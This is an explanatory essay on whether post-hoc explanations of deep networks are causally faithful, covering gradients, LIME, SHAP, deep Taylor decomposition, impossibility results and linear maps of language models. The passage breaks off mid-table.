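# Are post-hoc explanations of deep networks causally faithful, or only approximate stories?

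## What it means for an explanation of a network to be faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a neural network produces its outputs, worked out by analysing the network after training. It may be a heat map of the pixels that pushed an image classifier towards "dog", a small linear formula that mimics a credit-scoring network for applicants similar to a given one, or a diagram of the internal parts that let a language model copy a name from earlier in a sentence. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes. Some researchers hold that all such explanations are approximations, reliable near the cases their makers examined and unreliable elsewhere. Others hold that some networks, or parts of them, contain a mechanism that people can find, write down and confirm by experiment.

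### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of pixel brightnesses and the output is a list of scores, one per category. The first layer f₁ turns x into a new list, the second layer f₂ takes that list as its input, and so on to the last layer f_L. The whole network is therefore the composition f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …).

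A layer is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on the network's input. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has billions, until the outputs fit the data. Engineers don't decide what any individual neuron should do, so explanation has to come after training.

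Several kinds of explanation use the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row i and column j, ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes, at a particular x. The Jacobian gives the response exactly for infinitesimal changes but may be inaccurate for larger ones. In a ReLU network, for example, the derivatives stay constant until some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, and then they can jump.

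Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two steps:

h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

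The attention step moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes how much weight one position should give to the others, and brings over a weighted mix of their information. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step that this notation leaves out, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps added. This sum is exact, but it is not an explanation by itself. Each term depends on the terms before it, so the contributions on one input cannot be inferred from those on another.

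### Convincing and faithful

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, both of which people had been calling interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the weights and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Post-hoc explanation, for Lipton, concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?", and it can be useful without showing how the model works, as when a diagnosis system points a doctor to similar past cases. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, has features of both, since it starts after training but aims to learn how the model works.

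An explanation that convinces people may have nothing to do with the network. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme cases. A copy of all the weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. Alternatively, one could ask users how they would make the decision and present their reasons as the model's. Users would find this explanation entirely plausible, but it would be worthless as an account of the network.

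An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trust the sensible-looking highlights would make better decisions with this system than without it, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was right would already understand the model.

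An explanation can also be faithful to the network without being true of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a model can track a natural phenomenon perfectly through an internal structure that is nothing like the phenomenon's. A scientist who mistakes a faithful explanation of that model for an account of nature believes something false.

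### Three strengths of faithfulness

The weakest claim is that the explanation and the network give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. This is observational agreement. Consider a network with two inputs, whose output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations of zeros and ones. It computes logical AND on those inputs. At least three simple formulas fit:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | min(x₁, x₂) | x₁ · x₂ |
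|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three formulas give the same outputs on the four binary inputs but different outputs at (0.5, 0.5). Their derivatives also differ. At (0.9, 0.8), a small increase in x₁ raises the ReLU formula at rate 1 and the product at rate 0.8, but does not change the minimum.

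Testing on more inputs rules out more formulas, but even agreement on every input would not identify the mechanism. For example, the minimum of two numbers equals both x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Each expression describes a network with one hidden neuron, and the two networks give the same output for every pair of real numbers. Both return 0 for the input (1, 0). If we hold the hidden neuron at zero on this input, the first network returns 1 because its neuron had been subtracting 1, while the second still returns 0 because its neuron was already at zero.

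This is an intervention, and an explanation has interventional agreement if it also predicts what the network does when someone changes its internal values. To be testable in this way, an explanation must state which of its quantities corresponds to which value inside the network. (The theory of causal abstraction makes that correspondence precise.)

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race was one of the terms, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce many of the scores of a system that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS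 is such a system. ProPublica's model could therefore match the scores and still be wrong about what would happen if only a defendant's race changed.

An even stronger claim is that the explanation goes through the same internal steps as the network. An explanation can predict the effect of changing one neuron and leave everything around that neuron unexplained. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the explanation of each component be enough to reconstruct what that component computes, to within a chosen error. If the explanation describes every component and the connections between them exactly, it also gets the overall behaviour right. The data used to check the components matters too. Two internal values may always rise and fall together on ordinary data, so an explanation that confuses them will pass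 a check on that data. Gauderis and colleagues therefore distinguish checks on naturally occurring data from checks on data that includes interventions, and regard only the latter as a test of causal faithfulness.

More than one explanation can meet even this demand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections, is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that coarser descriptions of the same circuit can also be faithful. For example, a line-by-line description of a sorting program and the summary "repeatedly swap neighbours that are out of order" can both be correct.

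### The region of validity

A claim that an explanation is faithful needs a region of validity, meaning the inputs and interventions for which the explanation's predictions hold to a stated accuracy. For example, "this network computes AND" is exactly true on four inputs but may be false on a fifth. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, a picture of which pixels most affect an image classifier's output. The map is correct at one image but may look quite different after a single pixel changes.

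Sometimes it is easy to tell where an explanation stops matching its network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that play the video game Breakout. Language models had written the networks' weights directly, without any training, and the researchers asked two models to translate the networks back into Python code. One network had decision neurons with weights of 200 to 1,000, which are always either fully on or fully off, and its translations matched it even on boards that could never occur in play. Another had weights of about 3 in size and could be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur. Both translations are good explanations, but the second would fail a test on impossible boards.

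A claim that an explanation is faithful should state its accuracy as carefully as the inputs it covers. The average error over typical inputs can be tiny while the worst error is large, so the average suits everyday use but is a poor measure for safety. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), published criteria also differ in which inputs they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores, so they can rank the same explanations differently. Lyu and colleagues found no formal definition that the field accepts; researchers mostly define faithfulness through whichever test they run.

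### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong," regardless of how they perform on tests. If an explanation agreed completely with what the original model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation is worth having because it is simpler than the model, so it must differ from the model somewhere, and its user generally does not know where. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person facing a single decision cannot tell which group that decision falls into. Rudin's remedy, at least for high-stakes decisions, is to build models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

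Rao (2025) turns the argument into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Any explanation shorter than K(f) must differ from f on some input, because a shorter program that agreed with f everywhere would itself compute f, contradicting the definition of K(f).

The theorem also shows a gap in the objection. An exact description must be at least as long as the shortest program for the computation, but if the computation has structure, that program can be much shorter than the network. One of the Breakout networks has 20,486 weights, about 4% of them non-zero. Both Python translations of it chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The models that wrote the translations worked from the weights and the rules of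 the game, without running the network, and arrived at the same account: two neurons detect the ball's direction, four others compute the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle to that column.

That example proves that short exact descriptions of a network can exist, but the case was a favourable one. A language model designed the strategy before turning it into weights, whereas in a Breakout network trained in the ordinary way nearly all the weights are non-zero. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rule behind it, the written networks averaged about 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained one. Trained networks provide some evidence too. *Weights to Code* (2026) cites work by Michaud and colleagues that recovered programs matching the behaviour of recurrent networks, an older design that reads its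 input step by step. It also describes a fundamental gap between such programs and the continuous, high-dimensional workings of a transformer.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that for systems such as language models, the gap between faithful explanations and ones people can use will not close. If an explanation reproduces a model's output probabilities to any precision, someone who has it can encode the correct output y for input x in about −log Q(y|x) further bits, where Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program, apart from small terms. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long, and its length alone makes it useless to a person. By Suzuki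 and Wang's figures, reading the weights of a model with one billion parameters would take about four years without a pause.

They concede that a long string can have a short description if it is structured, as a million repetitions of "01" does. If a short program could do what language models do, their result would not be an obstacle. They think such a program is unlikely to exist, because text generation performed poorly until large models arrived, but they call this view a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

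### The two positions

Rudin, Suzuki and Wang, and Jacovi and Goldberg all regard post-hoc explanations as approximations, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Rudin would stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high, while Jacovi and Goldberg would keep the explanations and grade their faithfulness by model, task and region of the input space, so that users know when one is faithful enough. A 2023 NeurIPS workshop talk, *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, based a similar view on experiments. According to its abstract, consistent evidence indicates that post-hoc explanations of large networks are unfaithful under standard training.

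Researchers on the other side think a trained network has parts that can be discovered. Barez and colleagues trace this view to the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Some researchers in this tradition still want a complete causal account of what a model computes, while a more pragmatic camp settles for partial knowledge that helps to monitor or steer it. Gauderis and colleagues turn the compression reply into a research method by proposing to search for descriptions that break a network into simpler parts without changing its function. People who hold this view need not believe that every explanation is exact, or that any existing one covers a whole language model. Barez and colleagues grant that mechanistic accounts are often incomplete and hard to scale, but they regard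 these problems as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers".

A defender of the first position can accept the Breakout result, since Rudin would already call a network with a short exact description interpretable. The disagreement is over how much of an ordinarily trained network has such a description, and whether anyone can find it when it exists.

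## Gradients, surrogate models and Taylor expansions as local approximations

The simplest local approximation of a network is its first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network with a linear function near one input. Some popular explanation methods compute this expansion or something close to it. Others fit a linear function to the network's outputs over a wider region around the input.

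### The linearisation and its error

Let f(x) be one output of a network, such as the score for "dog", and let a be the input to explain. The gradient ∇f(a) is the row of the Jacobian that belongs to this output. Taylor's theorem gives

f(x) = f(a) + ∇f(a) · (x − a) + R(x)

The first two terms are the linearisation of f at a. The last term is the remainder, the amount by which the linearisation is wrong at x, and it has an exact formula:

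R(x) = ∫₀¹ [∇f(a + t(x − a)) − ∇f(a)] · (x − a) dt

At each point on the straight line from a to x, the bracket is the difference between the gradient there and the gradient at a, and the integral adds up the effect of these differences on the output. If the gradient is the same along the whole line, the linearisation is exact. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most ½M‖x − a‖², where ‖x − a‖ is the distance from a to x. A user who can tolerate an error of ε can therefore rely on the linearisation up to a distance of √(2ε/M). With ε = 0.5, that distance is 0.5 when M is 4 and 0.1 when M is 100, but M cannot be calculated from the gradient at a alone.

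A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, define the linear region of an input as the set of points that one can reach from the input without the gradient changing along the way. The network's linearisation at the input is exact throughout this region. Outside it, the error has no general bound because the gradient can be very different. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network, so the region around each input is tiny.

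A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to see this:

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(6x − 6)

The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1, so the output is 0 for negative x, 3x between 0 and 1, and 6 − 3x above 1. At a = 0.5 the output is 1.5 and the slope is 3, so the linearisation is 1.5 + 3(x − 0.5) = 3x. This is exact from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 it predicts 6 when the true value is 0. The remainder formula accounts for the whole difference, because the slope between 1 and 2 is −3 instead of 3, which puts the output 6 below the prediction by x = 2. Linearising at 0.999 would give the same wrong prediction, because the slope there is still 3 and is unaffected by the kink at x = 1.

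### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map, or saliency map, shows the size of the derivative of a chosen network score with respect to each pixel of an input image. Gradient maps often look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the plain gradient as an explanation for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs. They call a feature's score locally faithful if a positive score means that slightly increasing the feature raises the output and slightly decreasing it lowers the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient meets this condition, and they prove that any other method with similar guarantees must give scores with the same signs as the gradient.

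They also show why such a guarantee cannot be global, using an anomaly detector that computes the logistic function of x². Its output is lowest at x = 0 and rises in both directions. At x = −0.5 the output is about 0.56. Increasing x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but increasing x further to 1 raises it to about 0.73, so no single sign describes both changes. The nearer the input is to 0, the smaller the region around it in which the sign is right. Critics object that gradients can change sharply between neighbouring inputs. Potyka and colleagues answer that an explanation of an erratic model ought to be erratic, and that stable scores should be expected only from a stable model.

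A gradient measures sensitivity, but many users want to know how much each feature contributed to the output. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this gives w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which add up to the output. For a network, the method takes the slope at the input and applies it to the whole distance between the input and zero. In the two-neuron example at x = 2, the slope is −3 and gradient × input is −6, although f(2) and f(0) are both 0.

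Integrated gradients avoid this mismatch by using slopes from the whole distance. The user chooses a baseline input b, such as a black image, computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from b to x, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the results add up to exactly f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the example, with b = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 3 along the first half of the line and −3 along the second, so the integrated gradient is 0. This correctly gives the difference between f(2) and f(0). But raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output by 0.3, so it would be wrong to conclude that the feature has no effect.

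### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's outputs. It makes many variants of the input by switching some of its features off, runs the network on each variant, gives more weight to variants that resemble the original, and fits a simple function, usually a linear one with few terms. The simple function is called a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, write the fitting step as a choice of the surrogate g that minimises

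E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²] + Ω(g)

where x′ is a random point from the neighbourhood of x and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated surrogates. The first term is the average squared error of the explanation over the neighbourhood. Plumb and colleagues call it neighbourhood fidelity (lower is better).

The user of a surrogate can choose the size of the neighbourhood, which is impossible with a Taylor expansion, but a larger neighbourhood can make the fit less accurate. If we fit a line to the two-neuron example by least squares over the interval from 0 to 1, we get 3x, which is exact on that interval. Over the interval from 0 to 2, we get the constant 1.5, because the graph is a symmetrical tent. This constant is never off by more than 1.5, whereas 3x is off by 6 at one end, but it is exact at only two points and its typical error is about 0.87.

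SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(J) be the average output when the features in a set J keep their values from x and the other features take values from reference data. Adding feature j to the set changes this average by v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J). SHAP averages the change over all the orders in which one could add the features:

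Φⱼ(x) = Σ_J [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] · [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)]

Here d is the number of features, |J| is the size of J, and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so a version called KernelSHAP samples some of them and estimates the values by weighted regression. SHAP values are also complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output.

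Attributions can add up to the exact total without showing how the features interact. The table below shows three functions of two features at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference.

| Function | Output at (1, 1) | SHAP values | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (AND) | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (OR) | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 (average) | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ |

For AND, the feature that comes first in an order contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. For OR, the reverse is true. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is ½ under both functions. Integrated gradients also give each feature ½ for all three functions. Nobody can tell from these numbers what would happen if only the second feature changed.

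### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017, Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which applies Taylor's theorem to one layer at a time. They avoided a single expansion of the whole network because gradients of deep networks are noisy and an imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter the output. The method became the theoretical basis for layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular way of making heat maps for image classifiers.

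The method starts at the output and treats the score as "relevance" to share out. For each neuron in the last layer, it picks a root point, usually a nearby set of incoming values at which the neuron's relevance would be zero. It expands the relevance around the root point and gives each incoming value a share equal to the derivative times that value's difference from the root point. These shares become the relevance of the layer below, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input.

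The shares depend on the root point. Consider a single neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 1), where its output is 1. Three standard rules choose three different roots:

| Rule | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero root | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Nearest root | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs add up to 1. Increasing x₂ lowers the output, but x₂ gets a positive share in the second row because its value of 1 is below the 1.2 at the root. Each row is a correct comparison with its own root point, and the theory provides no principled way to choose between the root points.

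Sixt and Landgraf analysed repeating this step through a whole ReLU network. Taylor's theorem requires every root point to lie in the same linear region as the input to its layer. They proved that going layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, so tiny regions remain a problem for the method.

They then considered two ways of choosing the roots. Suppose that the root points stay fixed when the input to a layer changes slightly. The whole recursion then collapses to

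R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where R is the relevance, x̃ is the root point at the input layer and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With x̃ = 0 and no relevance at that point, this is gradient × input, the method that the decomposition was meant to improve on. Alternatively, the root points may move with the input. In that case the derivative of the root point enters the formula at every layer, and since the theory hardly restricts how the roots move, a user could justify any explanation at all.

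Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a network with random weights, three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. Under each of the four rules they tried, the network's gradient at some roots differed from its gradient at the input, so those roots lay outside the input's linear region. The network was untrained, but one counterexample refutes a general guarantee. Their result is also relevant to an earlier finding that randomising the network's last layer does not change the heat maps some of these rules produce.

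### Eight methods as one problem

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, head one section of their textbook "Explanations Linearize Models in Some Way". Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, had proved a precise version of this for eight popular methods. Each method chooses the linear function g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

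where x₀ is the input to explain, ξ is a random perturbation of it and ℓ is a loss that measures the disagreement between f and g at the perturbed input. The methods differ only in the perturbations and the loss. Some use the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and others the squared difference between their gradients. The last column of the next table applies each method to the two-neuron example at x = 2, with zero as the baseline.

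| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss compares | Result at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise of vanishing size | Gradients | −3 |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Gradients | −2.1 (noise of standard deviation 1) |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Random noise of a chosen size | Outputs | −2.1 (same noise) |
| Gradient × input | Points on the line to zero, very near the input | Gradients | −6 |
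| Integrated gradients | Points along the whole line to zero | Gradients | 0 |
| LIME | Some features set to zero, with more weight on small changes | Outputs | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | Some features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 0 |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Outputs | 0 |

Only the gradient and gradient × input use an infinitesimal neighbourhood. SmoothGrad and C-LIME use a cloud of points around the input, and the other four methods extend to the baseline. The results range from −6 to 0, although every method is correct by its own standard for the same function and input. Han and colleagues think this explains why methods so often disagree about the same prediction.

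They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the simple class G can achieve against f over all inputs. By the theorem, if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its greatest loss is at least d(f, G). They proved this by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood around it. In the two-neuron example, restricted to inputs from 0 to 2, the best line is the constant 1.5, with a greatest error of 1.5. Every other line errs by at least that much somewhere in the interval, however accurate it is elsewhere. When f itself belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the bound is trivial. The neighbourhood where the explanation fails may also contain no inputs that a user cares about.

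The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations, because the way a test perturbs the inputs largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

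### What a local explanation can establish

So far we have compared explanations with a known function. People who receive an explanation usually don't know the function, and they use the explanation to infer how the network behaves on other inputs.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, a user of any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at such inferences about the model's behaviour. A method is complete, as above, if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of its attributions for each function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

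The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Both f and −f are 0 at x = 0 and at x = 2, so with a baseline of zero, completeness forces the attribution at x = 2 to be 0 for both functions. But a small increase in x from 2 lowers f and raises −f, so someone who sees only the attribution has to guess the direction. The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it avoids this problem because its sign is right for small enough changes. The theorem shows that failures are possible in a class of models, but not how often they occur in networks that people train.

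Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether a local explanation tells its recipient anything beyond the prediction. They start from a class of functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the prediction at an input x₀ rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, the functions left after the explanation allow fewer combinations of predictions than those left after the prediction alone.

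By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for those whose gradients have a known maximum size. Any function in the class can be bent in a tiny region around x₀ to have any permitted gradient there, without changing its predictions on the sampled inputs. Gradients become informative if there is also a known limit on how fast they change, which is the M in the bound on the Taylor remainder. The gradient alone is not enough to predict the output at a distance r, but adding M makes it possible to predict it to within ½Mr².

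The other methods follow the same pattern. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited. It is uninformative even when each feature contributes separately through its own tree of unlimited depth, although it then recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly. For complex functions, any finite number of gradients or SHAP values is still uninformative.

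Günther and colleagues found explanations that work for complex functions because they come with a guaranteed region. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age below 50", together with the share of cases satisfying it that receive the same decision. If the share is exactly 100%, the recipient knows the decision throughout the region. A share of 99% does not guarantee the decision in any particular case, and for trees of unlimited depth such an anchor is uninformative. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision. If it is provably the nearest such input, every input closer to the original receives the same decision as the original. In practice, programs find counterfactuals by heuristic search, so they cannot give this guarantee.

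These results cover tabular data and concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty. They do not rule out probable conclusions, which are often enough for debugging a model. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the function only in a tiny area. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

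A recipient could also try to check explanations against other people's cases. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine a company that uses a model to screen job applicants and gives each applicant an explanation. An auditor collects the applicants' data, decisions and explanations, but has no access to the model. Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The auditor tries to estimate how many of the explanations have a classifier that disagrees with the model more often than is tolerable within its region.

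To do so, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside those regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million cases or more. This is a worst-case result, meaning that any auditing procedure given fewer cases will fail for some combination of model and explanations. They also gave a procedure that succeeds with about that many, so the size of the regions determines how many cases are needed.

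The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball around that point must either misclassify at least a sixth of the data in the ball or cover at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 30 dimensions, that fraction is about one in 69 trillion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real images to behave similarly but did not prove it. SHAP does not fit the framework because it specifies neither a region nor a local classifier that an auditor could check.

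Someone who has the network can create as many inputs in the region as they like and compare the explanation with the network directly, although they still have to decide which inputs are realistic. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend that auditors have access to the model.

### Wider regions, extra terms and smoother networks

Most of these difficulties have a partial remedy. The easiest is to publish the neighbourhood and the measured error with the explanation. Han and colleagues recommend treating the fit like any other machine learning problem, by dividing the perturbed inputs into training, validation and test sets and reporting the error on the test set. As far as they know, implementations of LIME do not do this, so a surrogate may fit its own small sample well and other inputs poorly. A measured average error does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate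 for any given input, but users can at least see where someone has checked it.

Another remedy is to add terms for interactions between features. A product term distinguishes the three functions that shared the same SHAP values, because the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. A longer Taylor expansion cannot supply these terms for a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. One has to fit the interactions instead, over a region wide enough to include the kinks. The number of terms also grows quickly, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and an AND of three features needs a three-way term.

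Plumb and colleagues instead changed the network. Their method, ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), trains a network to be approximately linear around each training example. At each step it samples points around an example, runs the network on them, fits a linear function to the outputs and computes the average squared error of the fit. It adds a multiple of this error to the usual training loss, so training favours networks that predict well and are easy to approximate. Ordinary penalties on large weights did not have this effect.

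They tested ExpO on small networks for tabular data, with all features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the networks' prediction errors and the errors of LIME's explanations on new inputs, for some of their datasets. They measured the explanation errors by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to those inputs.

| Task | Features | Prediction error, normal → ExpO | Explanation error, normal → ExpO |
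|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 11 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
| Community statistics | 102 | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 90 | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

The explanations became 28% to 92% more accurate on these tasks, with little or no loss in prediction accuracy. When the task was to predict whether patients would die in hospital, the explanation error fell from 0.182 to 0.051, while prediction accuracy stayed at about 83%.

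Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the better explanations. Participants had to raise a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's estimate of what each change would do. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal network's, and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the normal network probably benefited from its inaccurate explanations, because unexpected jumps in the price sometimes landed in the target range.

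ExpO shows that a network can have a wide region of validity and still predict well, at least with up to about a hundred inputs. But the improved explanations describe the retrained network. The size of the region depends on the network, so a better explanation method can measure it for a network that is already deployed but cannot enlarge it.

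## Linear maps through a language model: exact at one input, or averaged over many

A trained language model is nonlinear, so a researcher who wants a linear description has to find one that fits the existing network. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) describes a linear map that reproduces a model's output to about thirteen digits, but only for the prompt used to compute it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) computed one matrix per layer that anyone can apply to any prompt, though the result is approximate.

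### When a network equals its Jacobian times its input

Consider a ReLU network whose neurons have weights but no added constants, which engineers call biases. On a given input, each neuron is either on or off, so a layer of ReLUs has the same effect as multiplying the list of sums by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a three-layer network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, this gives

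f(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁ x

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on x, but they stay the same throughout the linear region around x. The derivative of f at x is therefore the product of the five matrices. That product is the Jacobian J(x), so

f(x) = J(x) x

For such a network, the terms of gradient × input add up to the output exactly, and the same matrix gives the right output everywhere in the linear region. In the earlier two-neuron example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(6x − 6), gradient × input missed the output by 6 at x = 2 because the second neuron has a bias of −6. Mohan and colleagues used the identity in 2019 to study networks that remove noise from images. In these networks, each row of J(x) holds the weights the network used to combine the noisy pixels into one clean pixel.

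### Freezing the nonlinear parts of a language model

Unmodified transformers do not satisfy the identity. Most use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, they rescale their vectors, and their attention weights depend on the input. Golden noticed that in many open-weight models each of these operations still has the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. If we compute A at one input x* and then hold it constant, the operation is linear in x.

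| Operation | Formula | Part that Golden holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √var(x) | √var(x) |
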